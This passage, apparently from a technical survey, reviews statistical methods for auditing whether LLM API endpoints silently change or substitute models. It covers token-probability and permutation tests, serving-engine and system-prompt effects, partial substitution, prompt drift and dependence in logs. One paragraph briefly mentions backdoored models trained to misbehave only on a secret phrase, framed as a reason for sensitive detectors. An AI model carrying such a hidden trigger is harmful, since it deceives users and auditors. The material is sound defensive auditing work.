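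The simplest version of B3IT raises an alarm when a token appears in one sample but not the other. This is far too sensitive with only three new answers per prompt. If two tokens are equally likely, three answers from an unchanged model will all be the same 25% of the time, so with five independent prompts the false-alarm rate is 76%. The experiments instead used the average difference in token frequencies. An auditor could set a valid threshold for this statistic by permuting the answers within each prompt. If every stored sample were split 25 to 25 between two tokens, and the model now gave only one of the two for each prompt, the p-value would be about 0.0008 from only 15 new tokens.

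In the field, Chauvin and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. They reported a change if the average difference stayed below a fixed threshold of 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the changes, a redirection of requests for Mistral 7B to a 14B model. The rule has no proven false-alarm rate, but a confirmed case is better evidence than the log-probability study could provide.

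B3IT works on closed models, but it compares an endpoint only with its own earlier outputs. Border inputs often differ between providers serving the same model, so using one provider as the reference for another could cause false alarms. The auditor must also see the model's first token, which is impossible when the API hides the model's reasoning.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare providers in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* by asking the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colors, because models differ in which options they choose most often. The auditor collects 50 answers to each of five such prompts, compares their frequencies with those of 1,000 stored reference answers per prompt using Pearson's chi-squared test, and combines the five p-values. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for four recent models, including Claude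 Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. The combined p-value relies on large-sample approximations, but permuting answers within each prompt could replace them. The main experiments replaced the whole model, so they do not show how well the method detects compression or fine-tuning.

### Why AUC is not power

The AUC summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds, including ones that would raise a false alarm half the time. An auditor uses one threshold and needs to know the detector's power there, which can differ greatly between two detectors with the same AUC.

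Suppose detector A's scores are normally distributed and every change raises them by 1.81 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of 0.90. Detector B scores 80% of changes higher than any unchanged model, so it always detects them, but it can't distinguish the other 20% from no change. Its AUC is also 0.90, because it ranks 80% of pairs correctly and the rest at chance.

| False-alarm rate | Power of A | Power of B |
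|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% | 81% |
| 1% | 30% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 80% |

An auditor who checks many endpoints at a strict significance level would much prefer B, but the AUC gives no reason to choose it. The AUC is still useful for comparing detectors before anyone has chosen a level, and it doesn't depend on whether each detector's threshold is valid.

The average also depends on which changes a benchmark includes. The MMD test's AUC of 0.670 on TinyChange is consistent with its median power of 77.4% in the earlier simulations, because many TinyChange alterations are much smaller than 4-bit compression. When Chauvin and colleagues (2025) removed parameters, the MMD test reached an AUC of 0.9 only after they had removed half, whereas log-probability tracking reached it after they had removed about one in a thousand.

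Miao and colleagues report "detection success", the share of correct decisions across 16 equally weighted cases, in which the endpoint serves either the advertised model or one of 15 substitutes. A test that always raised an alarm would score 94%. With ten answers per prompt, their method scored lower than that for GLM-5.3, at 91.5%. With 50 answers, it scored above 99.5% for all four models in this comparison, which means the false-alarm rate was below 8% but not necessarily below 5%.

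### How small a change should trigger an alarm

Log-probability tracking and B3IT can often detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. Such a step changes the parameters so little that an audit's findings about refusals or accuracy would almost certainly still hold, but an auditor who wants to know whether they do would have to investigate the alarm. A shift in the first-token probabilities for the prompt "x" doesn't indicate how the model's answers to real questions have changed.

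Chauvin and colleagues (2025) argue that providers should disclose any systematic change, since even a small one can affect the reproducibility of research. High sensitivity also matters for security, because an attacker could train a model to misbehave only when it receives a secret phrase. If the model's ordinary answers looked the same as before, an MMD test on them would miss the change, but a detector that responds to tiny changes in the parameters might catch it.

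The size of a change in a model's parameters is a poor measure of its importance. All the detectors on TinyChange had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, because it altered the models very little at the benchmark's settings. Yet LoRA can make a model harmful. Zhu and colleagues used it to do so with 500 examples of harmful question answering and a higher learning rate, and their rank test detected the change within the first pass through the data.

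The sampling temperature affects which changes the test can detect. At temperature 1, random token choices hide small changes in the model, which is one reason the MMD test did poorly on TinyChange. At temperature 0, the test is more sensitive to a shift in the most likely answer but can miss a change in the less likely ones. An auditor concerned about a dangerous answer that appears 2% of the time should sample at the temperature people use.

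An auditor can also use one-token requests to decide when to run a more expensive test, as Chauvin and colleagues (2025) suggest. The auditor monitors an endpoint with these requests and, after an alarm, collects new answers to the prompts from the original audit. The auditor then runs a permutation test on those answers and the stored reference sample to decide whether to report drift. If the model's answers to the audit prompts have not changed, each permutation test has a false-alarm rate of at most α, however often the one-token monitor is wrong. This bound requires that the new answers and the reference sample be exchangeable and that the auditor used neither of them to trigger the alarm.

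## When the outputs change but the model has not

A test can correctly detect a change in outputs even when the model's weights are the same. The provider may have added a system prompt or moved the model to different software, or users may have started asking different questions. Whether detecting such a change is useful depends on what the auditor wanted to know.

### Serving choices

An inference engine is the software that loads a model's weights and generates answers. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open-weight models on five engines and a reference implementation, keeping the weights, hardware and requested settings the same. The largest gap was on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.5% with the reference implementation and 61.9% with the Ollama engine.

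Hidden default settings explain much of this gap. Ollama applies a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared and so interferes with step-by-step reasoning. Switching it off raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also inserted an extra marker at the start of the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. Pape and colleagues mostly used greedy decoding, but large differences between engines remained at a temperature of 0.7.

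The choice of engine can affect safety as well as accuracy. It changed the same model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts by 8.9 percentage points. An audit's safety findings may therefore no longer hold after a change of engine, even if the weights stay the same.

Hidden system prompts are harder to see, but they can affect the token counts that APIs report. Wang and colleagues formatted their messages with each model's official template, then compared their own token counts with the provider's. The counts differed for 44% of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter. Nine endpoints had a constant surplus, ranging from 1 to 25 tokens between endpoints, which suggests that the provider was adding text. Few providers announce such changes. When Gao and colleagues wrote up their 2024 audit, only two of the nine companies disclosed optimizations that alter the distribution of answers.

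### Numerical noise

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The order of additions depends on the batch size, which varies with how busy the service is, so the same request can produce slightly different token probabilities at different times.

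Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows how far these small differences can spread. The lab asked a large Qwen model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, where every answer should be the same, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

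The most common text appeared only 78 times. An auditor who stored one answer and compared it with a later one would therefore find a difference more than 90% of the time, even if the model had not changed. A permutation test avoids this mistake if both samples contain the same kind of noise, because the noise is then part of their shared distribution.

The noise may differ, however, if the reference comes from the auditor's own machine. Suppose that machine handles one request at a time and returns the same text ten times, while a busy server returns ten mostly different texts. With the exact-match kernel, a permutation test will almost certainly raise an alarm. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes further sources of variation. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, and which part can depend on other people's requests in the batch.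 Providers also often use several types of processor.

Fixing the order of additions removes the noise on a given machine. With software that does this, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. According to *LLM-42* (2026), deterministic inference remains largely confined to debugging and verification, probably because of this slowdown. An auditor usually can't ask for it, but can collect both samples at similar times of day or use a higher temperature, since the randomness of ordinary sampling far outweighs numerical noise (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025). These measures protect against batching effects but not against hidden settings like Ollama's.

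### Which model, or which behavior?

AgentProv, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, tests a model's tool choices. They designed it to respond to the model itself and not to the text a provider adds around it. It distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open-weight models, as did Gao and colleagues' MMD test, Model Equality Testing, and Zhu and colleagues' rank test. In 36 comparisons where both samples came from the same model, AgentProv and the MMD test raised no false alarms, and the rank test raised two.

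The tests differed much more when Wang and colleagues added a system prompt to five small models and changed nothing else. The table shows how many of the five models each test rejected.

| Added system prompt | AgentProv | MMD test | Rank test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Customer-service instructions, about 50 tokens | 1 | 4 | 5 |
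| Share of all 15 comparisons | 7% | 67% | 53% |

With only 15 comparisons, AgentProv's true rate could plausibly be as high as 32%. The MMD test also had 50 answers per prompt, five times as many as in most of Gao and colleagues' simulations, which made it more sensitive to any difference. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues added instructions like those that agent software uses to control tool calls. AgentProv then rejected two of six unchanged models, the MMD test rejected four, and the rank test rejected all six.

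Wang and colleagues count all these rejections as false positives because they want to know which model an endpoint serves. If the question is whether the answers have changed, the rejections may well be correct, because even a one-space system prompt can change the distribution of answers. AgentProv's one rejection in the table had a similar cause, since the longer prompt changed the format of Gemma 3 1B's tool calls and therefore the outcomes that the test records.

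Such an alarm is usually useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a product still behaves as it did. The Grok incidents of 2025 came from altered system prompts, and a test designed to ignore system prompts might have missed them. AgentProv also missed some changes that customers would care about. It accepted a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 7B that the other two tests rejected, and it accepted a simulated endpoint that answered half the requests with GPT-4o and half with the cheaper GPT-4o mini.

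Running both kinds of test can help diagnose an alarm. The MMD test rejected eight of nine OpenRouter endpoints, and AgentProv rejected two. The MMD test rejected all five endpoints with surplus tokens, while AgentProv rejected only the one with 25 surplus tokens. This pattern fits the idea that hidden prompts had changed the text but not the model. Wang and colleagues could not confirm this because the providers did not reveal what they were running.

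### Testing against a set of acceptable configurations

An auditor who considers some serving choices acceptable can include them in the null hypothesis. Let C be the set of acceptable configurations, which might cover several temperatures, numerical precisions and system prompts, and let P_c be the distribution of outputs under configuration c. The composite null hypothesis is that the current output distribution Q equals P_c for at least one c in C.

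To test whether the current sample could have come from any configuration in C, the auditor generates a reference sample under each configuration, compares each one with the current sample, and raises an alarm only if every comparison rejects. This is the same as using the largest p-value. The rule extends the one that Gao and colleagues used for 32-bit and 16-bit weights, and it keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α for the same reason, however many configurations C contains. With permutation tests, this guarantee holds for finite samples. Only the reference samples increase in number, so the auditor needs no more answers from the provider.

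The guarantee covers only the configurations in C. If C contains only the temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, the guarantee does not cover an honest provider running at 0.85. It also does not cover a provider that sends some requests to a 16-bit copy and others to an 8-bit copy, unless the auditor includes that mixture. Adding configurations to C reduces the risk of leaving out an honest provider but also reduces the test's power.

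Deciding what belongs in C requires judgment as well as statistics. If an audit certified a model's accuracy, accepting a repetition penalty that lowers accuracy by more than ten points would defeat the audit's purpose. But excluding that penalty from an audit meant only to detect whether the provider substituted another model could lead to a false accusation.

The same approach can allow for harmless differences in wording. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. The model answered yes about 87.0% of the time when the prompt wrote the name as "RA Fisher" and 94.8% with "R.A. Fisher". The paper gives the second prompt in two slightly different versions, so the punctuation may not explain the whole gap. With 250 answers to each prompt, an ordinary test would detect a gap of this size about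 80% of the time, although few users would care about it.

Acharyya and colleagues define a set of prompts that the user considers equivalent. They estimate the rate of "yes" answers for several prompts from the set and raise an alarm only if a new prompt's rate is far from all of them. Their test handles only yes-or-no answers, and its bound on false alarms holds only in large samples. The test also loses power as the auditor adds equivalent prompts without collecting more answers to each, because one of the estimated rates is more likely to fall near the new prompt's rate by chance.

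### Partial substitution and API-TAIL

A composite null makes it especially hard to catch a provider that substitutes a cheaper model for only a small share of requests. If the provider answers a share ρ of requests with the substitute, the squared MMD from the genuine model is ρ² times its value under full substitution, or one hundredth of that value when ρ is 10%. A legitimate change of temperature can easily produce a larger distance.

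Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a paper published in October by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, approach the problem by looking for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. They run the model's published weights on each answer and compute

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of the token at position t, the negative logarithm of its probability. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal of tokens sampled from the model at that position. If the advertised model wrote the answer at the temperature used for scoring, z should be roughly standard normal. A substitute model is more likely to use tokens to which the advertised model assigns low probability, which makes z large.

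The auditor doesn't know the provider's temperature, so API-TAIL uses the one that brings the sum of the z values closest to zero. It then counts the unusual answers, those with z above 3. To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues simulated honest audits under 16 to 19 configurations, including different temperatures, penalties and precisions, and a default system prompt. They calculated the 95th percentile of the count for each configuration and used the largest. For short answers from Qwen3.8 27B, the threshold was seven, so an alarm required at least eight unusual answers out of 200. A provider that sent 10% of requests to another model would return about 20 answers from that model, and not all of them would look unusual.

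Mei and colleagues then applied the test to real answers from 26 ordinary endpoints that they treated as honest. The table shows the highest false-alarm rate among them and each test's power to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests. The substitute was a close relative of the advertised model, either the previous Qwen release or a smaller Gemma.

| Advertised model | Maximum answer length | API-TAIL's highest false-alarm rate | API-TAIL's power | Power of MMD and rank tests |
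|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 30 tokens | 3.5% | 33% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 400 tokens | 0.2% | 69% | Not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30 tokens | 0.3% | 89% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 400 tokens | 6.9% | 100% | Not tested |

The zeros come from adapted versions of the older tests. The MMD test had only two answers per prompt from each side, whereas Gao and colleagues used ten on average. Mei and colleagues also tried ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, on Qwen with 11 configurations, and the power was again zero, even at 25% substitution. The calibration's single threshold, set high enough for the most extreme acceptable configuration, is a more important limitation. Comparing the endpoint with each configuration separately, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given the MMD test more power, although the substituted answers would still have been too rare to detect easily.

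API-TAIL requires the advertised model's weights, so it can't check a closed model. When the previous Qwen release came from the developer's own platform, the test's power on long answers was at most 7%, even with 400 requests and 25% substitution. The test's bound on false alarms comes from simulation and applies only to configurations in the set. Mei and colleagues allowed false-alarm rates of up to 10% on real endpoints, so the 6.9% in the table met their standard but would exceed a 5% limit.

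API-TAIL's results on other endpoints depend heavily on the choice of configurations. Without penalties in the set, it flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of short-answer audits. Even with the full set, 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer audits flagged a provider that openly adds its own system prompt. Mei and colleagues had excluded that provider's endpoint from the 26, along with others that used 4-bit weights or ignored the requested temperature.

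### When the prompts change

Logged outputs can also change because people ask different things. Suppose a model refuses 2% of coding questions and 12% of requests for essays. In June, 90% of prompts are about coding and 10% ask for essays, so the model refuses 3% of all prompts. In September, the mix is 60% coding and 40% essays, so it refuses 6%. The refusal rate has doubled, although the model treats each kind of request exactly as before.

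The most reliable solution is to collect answers to a fixed set of prompts, which removes this source of drift. If the reference model is still available, the auditor can get a similar result by running it on prompts from the current model's log and comparing its answers with the logged ones. The rank test suits this design because it needs only one answer per prompt from the current model. Neither method works if only a log of the reference model's answers remains.

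With two logs, the auditor can match the samples by keeping only reference outputs whose mix of prompts resembles the current one. If each log in the example contains 100 outputs and the June log has only ten essays, a 60:40 mix of coding answers to essays leaves 15 coding answers and ten essays, so the auditor discards 75 outputs. The auditor can instead keep every output and shuffle labels only within each topic, using a statistic that compares only outputs on the same topic. This test is finite-sample valid if, under the null hypothesis, outputs within each topic are exchangeable.

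Topics are not always so distinct, and context can include continuous quantities such as the time of day. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, developed a test for these cases. It has six steps:

1. For each output, record its context and a label, "reference" or "current".
2. Set aside the contexts of about a quarter of the current outputs. At each of these contexts, use the remaining data to compute an MMD that gives most weight to outputs with similar contexts. Average the results to get the observed statistic.
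3. Train a classifier to estimate, from context alone, the probability that an output is current.
4. Give each output a new random label, "current" with its estimated probability and "reference" otherwise.
5. Recompute the statistic, and repeat steps 4 and 5 many times.
6. Take the share of recomputed values above the observed one as the p-value.

In the example, 40 of the 50 essays are current, so each essay gets the label "current" with probability 0.8. For coding answers, the probability is 60/150, or 0.4. The relabeled samples therefore have about the same mix of topics as the real ones. An ordinary shuffle would put about 25 essays in each sample, and the real difference in topics would then look like drift. The published p-value formula omits the 1 usually added to both the numerator and the denominator, which an auditor should restore.

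The test makes three assumptions. Each combination of output, context and label must be an independent draw from one distribution. Given the context, whether an output falls in the old or new period must not depend on what either version of the model would have answered. This fails if the recorded context is too coarse. For example, if students ask for longer essays in September and the auditor records only "essay", the test may report a change in the model when there was none. Every context in the current log must also have had some chance of appearing in the reference log. If nobody asked for essays in June, the June log has no essays from the old model to compare with the new ones.

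Unlike the test that shuffles within topics, this one has no finite-sample guarantee, because the new labels depend on how well the classifier estimates the probabilities. It did well in Cobb and Van Looveren's experiments, which used synthetic data and photographs instead of language-model logs. On synthetic data, even a slight narrowing of the context made ordinary two-sample tests badly miscalibrated, while the conditional test kept its false-alarm rate close to the chosen level.

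Matching also worked in that simple case but became unreliable when the context was six predicted class probabilities for each photograph. In the photograph experiment, the conditional test was more powerful than an ordinary MMD test when one or two of the six image categories had changed, and about equally powerful when three or more had.

The choice of context also determines which changes the test can detect. A context based on the model's own answers, such as their length, could hide the drift the auditor is looking for. Later messages in a conversation carry a similar risk because users write them in response to the model. The opening prompt is a safer choice. Outputs that arrive in runs are still not independent, whichever context the auditor chooses.

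## Logged outputs that depend on one another

Outputs within each log can depend on one another even when the prompts in the two logs match. The permutation threshold relies on exchangeable outputs, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that a permutation test is a test of exchangeability. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the order of the outputs matters. The order can matter because the model changed between the two periods, or because neighboring outputs resemble one another even though the model stayed the same.

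### How logs break exchangeability

A chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so its earlier answers affect its later ones. If a user asks for bullet points in the first message, the model may use them in the next nine answers. Two turns from one conversation therefore tend to be more alike than two turns from different conversations. The steps of an agent run can depend on one another even more closely, because an early decision, such as which file to edit, determines much of what follows.

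In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that the unit of analysis should be the whole interaction history rather than a single prompt and answer. Each prompt can depend on everything before it, including the model's answers, tool outputs and user feedback. Xie concludes that exchangeability is hard to justify for multi-turn conversations, tool use, document retrieval or interactive editing. The article doesn't measure how strong the dependence is in real logs, so auditors have to estimate it from their own logs.

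Separate conversations from the same user can also depend on one another. A log of 500 conversations may come from only 60 users. People return with similar questions, keep the same saved instructions, and change how they ask after seeing earlier answers.

Caching can fill a log with exact copies of one answer. Suppose an unchanged model answers a question "yes" half the time, but the service stores its first answer each week and returns it to everyone who asks the same question. An auditor who collects ten answers to that question from each of two weeks has only two independent draws. Half the time the two draws differ, and a permutation test then gives a p-value of 2/184,756, or about 0.00001.

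Time and server load affect many users at once. People ask about work on Tuesday mornings and about dinner on Saturdays. Song notes that a weekly pattern, or persistence from one day to the next, can break exchangeability even without a lasting change. During a busy hour, many requests may go through the same servers in large batches. Faults like Anthropic's "sticky" routing in 2025 also cause bad answers to occur in runs.

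### Why shuffling sets the threshold too low

Suppose the auditor records one number for each output, such as its length, and compares the averages of the two samples. If the outputs are independent and each has variance σ², the average of n outputs has variance σ²/n. If they are dependent, the variance is F times as large, where

F = 1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/n) ρₖ

The sum runs from k = 1 to n − 1, and ρₖ is the correlation between outputs k places apart. When nearby outputs are positively correlated, F is greater than 1, because long answers then tend to come in runs, which makes the average length vary more from sample to sample than it would if the outputs were independent.

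Shuffling breaks up the runs, so the shuffled differences vary about as much as they would if the outputs were independent. The resulting threshold is right for F = 1 but too low for the real log.

In an autoregressive sequence, the correlation is ρ between consecutive outputs, ρ² between outputs two places apart, and so on. In a long log, F is then close to (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which is 3 when ρ is 0.5. If the log consists of independent sessions of s turns, and any two turns in the same session have correlation ρ, then F = 1 + (s − 1)ρ. Sessions of 10 turns with a correlation of 0.3 give F = 3.7.

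In large samples, a two-sided test at level 0.05 raises an alarm when the size of the difference exceeds 1.96 times the standard deviation found by shuffling. The true standard deviation is √F times as large, so the false-alarm rate is 2[1 − Φ(1.96/√F)], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Dependence | F | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive outputs correlated at 0.2 | 1.5 | 11% |
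| Consecutive outputs correlated at 0.5 | 3 | 26% |
| Consecutive outputs correlated at 0.8 | 9 | 51% |
| Sessions of 10 turns, correlation 0.1 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Sessions of 10 turns, correlation 0.3 | 3.7 | 31% |
| Agent runs of 50 steps, correlation 0.1 | 5.9 | 42% |

Even a weak correlation between steps makes the true variance much larger than the shuffled variance in long agent runs, because each step is correlated with many others in the same run. Collecting more sessions does not fix this, since both variances shrink together and their ratio, F, stays the same. When F = 3.7, 300 turns estimate the average about as precisely as 81 independent outputs would.

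These rates also apply to the MMD when an agent chooses between two tools. With the exact-match kernel, the squared MMD is twice the squared difference between the two samples' shares of tool A, so a permutation test gives the same p-value with either statistic.

The problem can be much worse when the kernel compares many features at once. Suppose the kernel gives equal weight to 20 independent features, each with F = 3. In large samples, the squared MMD is then proportional to a chi-square variable with 20 degrees of freedom, which varies much less relative to its average than it would with one feature. Tripling it therefore pushes nearly every value over the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is 96%, compared with 26% for one feature. Text embeddings have hundreds of features, so a kernel test on a log of conversations may be less reliable than a simple test on refusal rates.

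The same effect appears in the similarities between pairs. If two samples of 100 outputs each contain ten conversations of ten turns, then under the true labels 9% of the pairs within a sample come from the same conversation, and none of the pairs between samples do. Shuffling the labels makes the share about 4.5% both within and between samples. The extra similarity between outputs from the same conversation therefore cancels out of the shuffled distances but not the observed one.

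Dependence can also make the threshold too high. Suppose both logs cover the same number of complete weeks, and the day of the week accounts for 20% of the variance in answer length. If the outputs are otherwise independent and the logs contain equal numbers of them for each day, the weekly pattern cancels exactly in the observed difference but not in the shuffled ones. The false-alarm rate is then about 3%, and the test loses power. Shuffling only among outputs from the same day of the week corrects this, just as shuffling within prompts does for a fixed list of prompts.

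### Shuffling whole sessions or users

If sessions are independent, the auditor can keep each one intact and shuffle the labels of whole sessions. The earlier proof then applies with sessions in place of outputs. The test is finite-sample valid however strongly the turns inside a session depend on one another, provided whole sessions are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which uses permutation to calibrate similarity scores, recommends restricted shuffles of this kind for grouped data. Song gives a medical example in which each patient has a series of measurements. To test for a change from earlier patients to later ones, the analyst shuffles whole patient records.

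Sessions vary in length, and a few long ones could dominate the result. The auditor can prevent this by defining the similarity of two sessions as the average of k(x, x′) over all pairs of turns, one from each session. This average is also a kernel, so the auditor can use it to compute an MMD that weights every session equally. A change in session length may still trigger an alarm, because late turns can differ from early ones.

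When the test permutes whole sessions, the number of sessions determines the smallest possible p-value. The auditor therefore needs at least four sessions on each side of the comparison to reach the 0.05 level, even if each session is an agent run of 100 steps.

If the same users start several conversations, the auditor should shuffle whole users instead of sessions. This does not work for users who appear in both periods, since their outputs are already split between the two samples. Bugni, Bunting and Ren (2024), in *Marginal homogeneity tests with panel data*, study this kind of data, in which independent people are observed in several periods, and shuffle the time labels within each person. For two periods, this means either swapping all of a user's reference outputs with all of that user's current ones or leaving both in place.

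The test is valid in finite samples if, under the null hypothesis, swapping a user's two periods does not change their joint distribution. With u repeat users there are 2ᵘ arrangements, and swapping every user at once leaves the MMD unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/2ᵘ. The test therefore needs at least six repeat users to reach the 0.05 level, since six give a smallest p-value of 2/64, or 0.031.

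Bugni and colleagues also consider periods that are not exchangeable but whose outputs have the same distribution. With two periods, their test still has the right false-alarm rate in large samples, but with three or more they must first rescale the statistic. They prove these large-sample results for a statistic based on cumulative distributions of single numbers, so the results do not automatically extend to an MMD on text. Their finite-sample result holds for any statistic, including an MMD on text.

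### Shuffling blocks of a continuous log

Some logs have no natural sessions. For example, a monitoring program might record one answer every hour, with the dependence between answers fading gradually as they get further apart in time. The auditor can cut such a log into blocks of consecutive outputs and shuffle the blocks, which preserves the dependence within each block.

Song tested this on sequences of 120 normally distributed numbers with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbors, checking each sequence for a shift in the average at an unknown time with 199 shuffles. Song measured false alarms on 1,000 sequences with no change, and power on 500 in which the average rose by 0.85 standard deviations halfway through.

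| What Song shuffled | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Individual observations | 48.8% | 94.8% |
| Blocks of 5 | 10.4% | 70.4% |
| Blocks of 10 | 7.3% | 56.2% |
| Blocks of 15 | 5.5% | 40.6% |
| Blocks of 20 | 4.5% | 22.0% |

When calibrated by shuffling individual observations, Song's test raised a false alarm on 488 of the 1,000 sequences (48.8%). This rate is well above the 26% in the earlier table because the test searched over many possible change times, which gave it more chances to flag a run as a change. Its 94.8% power means little when it also raises an alarm on almost half of unchanged sequences.

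Short blocks leave some excess false alarms because the end of one block is correlated with the start of the next. For a plain comparison of two long samples with the same correlation, the variance formula gives false-alarm rates of about 9%, 7% and 6% for blocks of 5, 10 and 20 outputs.

Longer blocks reduce this excess but leave fewer units to shuffle. With blocks of 20, Song had only six blocks. Song's test could still raise an alarm because its result depended on the order of the blocks, and six blocks can be ordered in 720 ways. But an audit that compares three blocks with three others cannot reach the 0.05 level.

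Block permutation is valid in finite samples only if the blocks are exchangeable. Kang and Seo (2026) prove this in *DOMIC* for their test, which looks for changes in how two variables are related. They note that dependent series meet the condition only approximately. On autoregressive data, shuffling individual time points gave a false-alarm rate of 24.5%. Shuffling blocks of 20 or 50 points gave a rate within one standard error of the intended 5%.

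Kang and Seo set the block length to five times the integrated autocorrelation time, which is the value of F for a long log. A correlation of 0.5 between neighbors gives F = 3 and so blocks of 15, the length at which Song's false-alarm rate was 5.5%. Ideally, the auditor would estimate F from an older log. When Kang and Seo estimated it from the data they were testing, the false-alarm rate in one setting was 9.0%, compared with 6.5% for fixed block lengths. The 9.0% has a standard error of two points, however. They have no proof that covers a block length chosen this way.

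The block test also had low power. It raised an alarm 7.0% of the time after a moderate change in the relationship between two autocorrelated variables, about as often as with no change. After a stronger change, it raised an alarm 19% to 22% of the time.

An auditor can test whether a log needs blocks. Kang and Seo compute how strongly each value correlates with earlier ones, shuffle the series many times, and check whether the correlations are unusually strong in the original order. For text, the auditor could use the average kernel similarity of consecutive outputs instead of correlations, and shuffle within each sample separately so that drift between the samples does not affect the result. A low p-value shows that the outputs are not exchangeable, but outputs that are not exchangeable can still give a high p-value, especially in a small sample.

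Calendar cycles cause a separate problem, because blocks from different parts of a cycle have different distributions. Kang and Seo encountered this with hourly weather records. When they tested for changes at randomly chosen dates, restricting the shuffles to the same season lowered the rejection rate from 9.7% to 5.4%. For a chatbot log with a weekly cycle, the auditor could use whole weeks as blocks, but would then need at least four weeks per side.

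### Thinning

Thinning means discarding outputs until those that remain are nearly independent. If the sessions in a log are independent, the auditor can keep one turn from each to get independent outputs. An ordinary permutation test on these outputs is finite-sample valid if they have the same distribution under the null hypothesis. Choosing the turn at random samples from the whole conversation, while always choosing the first avoids answers that depend on the user's reaction to earlier ones.

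Keeping only one turn per session discards useful information. With ten turns per session and a correlation of 0.3 between turns, the average of a whole session is as informative as 2.7 independent outputs, while a single turn counts as one. Shuffling whole sessions is usually better. Keeping one turn per session makes sense when grading takes a lot of work, because the auditor has to read only a tenth of the log.

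In a continuous log, the auditor keeps outputs at a fixed interval. If neighboring outputs have a correlation of 0.5, keeping every fifth one reduces the correlation to 0.03 and the false-alarm rate to about 5.7%. This leaves 60 outputs from a log of 300, although the full log carries about as much information as 100 independent ones.

Solowjow, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Kernel Two-sample Test for Dynamical Systems*, estimate the necessary gap from data. They take many independent recordings of a process and measure the dependence between points separated by a given gap, using a kernel statistic closely related to the MMD. They then widen the gap until a test no longer detects the dependence. In a study of people walking on a treadmill, each recording had about 14,000 points, and a gap of 400 left them with 25. A gap of about 600 would have fitted their theory better, but they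 had too little data to use it.

The dependence never reaches exactly zero, so the guarantee for a thinned continuous log is approximate. When there are few recordings, failing to detect dependence at a given gap is also only weak evidence of independence. Using the thinned walking data, Solowjow and colleagues identified who was wearing a knee brace with 95.7% accuracy, but this does not measure the test's false-alarm rate.

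### The wild bootstrap

Instead of discarding outputs, an auditor can calculate a threshold that allows for their dependence. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, do this for the MMD by multiplying the outputs' contributions by random weights. The method is simplest with n outputs in each sample. Pair the outputs in order and define

h(i, j) = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xⱼ, yᵢ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ)

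The average of h(i, j) over all i and j is the biased estimate of the squared MMD. The test then has three steps:

1. Generate random weights W₁ to Wₙ that average zero and change slowly along the sequence, for example with Wₜ = e^(−1/ℓ) Wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/ℓ)) εₜ, where each εₜ is an independent standard normal number.
2. Compute the average of Wᵢ Wⱼ h(i, j) over all i and j.
3. Repeat many times, and raise an alarm if the observed squared MMD exceeds the 95th percentile of these values.

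Outputs that are close together in the log get similar weights, so the contributions from a run of similar outputs add up instead of canceling. The length ℓ controls how slowly the weights change and plays the same role as a block length. The multiplier bootstrap for independent data draws each output's weight independently.

Chwialkowski and colleagues tried the method on samples of 500 points from a two-variable normal distribution. The points in some samples were independent, while other samples came from a Gibbs sampler, which generates each point from the previous one. All the samples had the same underlying distribution, so every alarm was false. The table compares permutation with two versions of the wild bootstrap, one using the weights as generated and one first subtracting their average.

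| Samples | Permutation | Original weights | Centered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both independent | 4.0% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| One from the Gibbs sampler | 52.8% | 5.2% | 10.5% |
| Both from the Gibbs sampler | 68.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |

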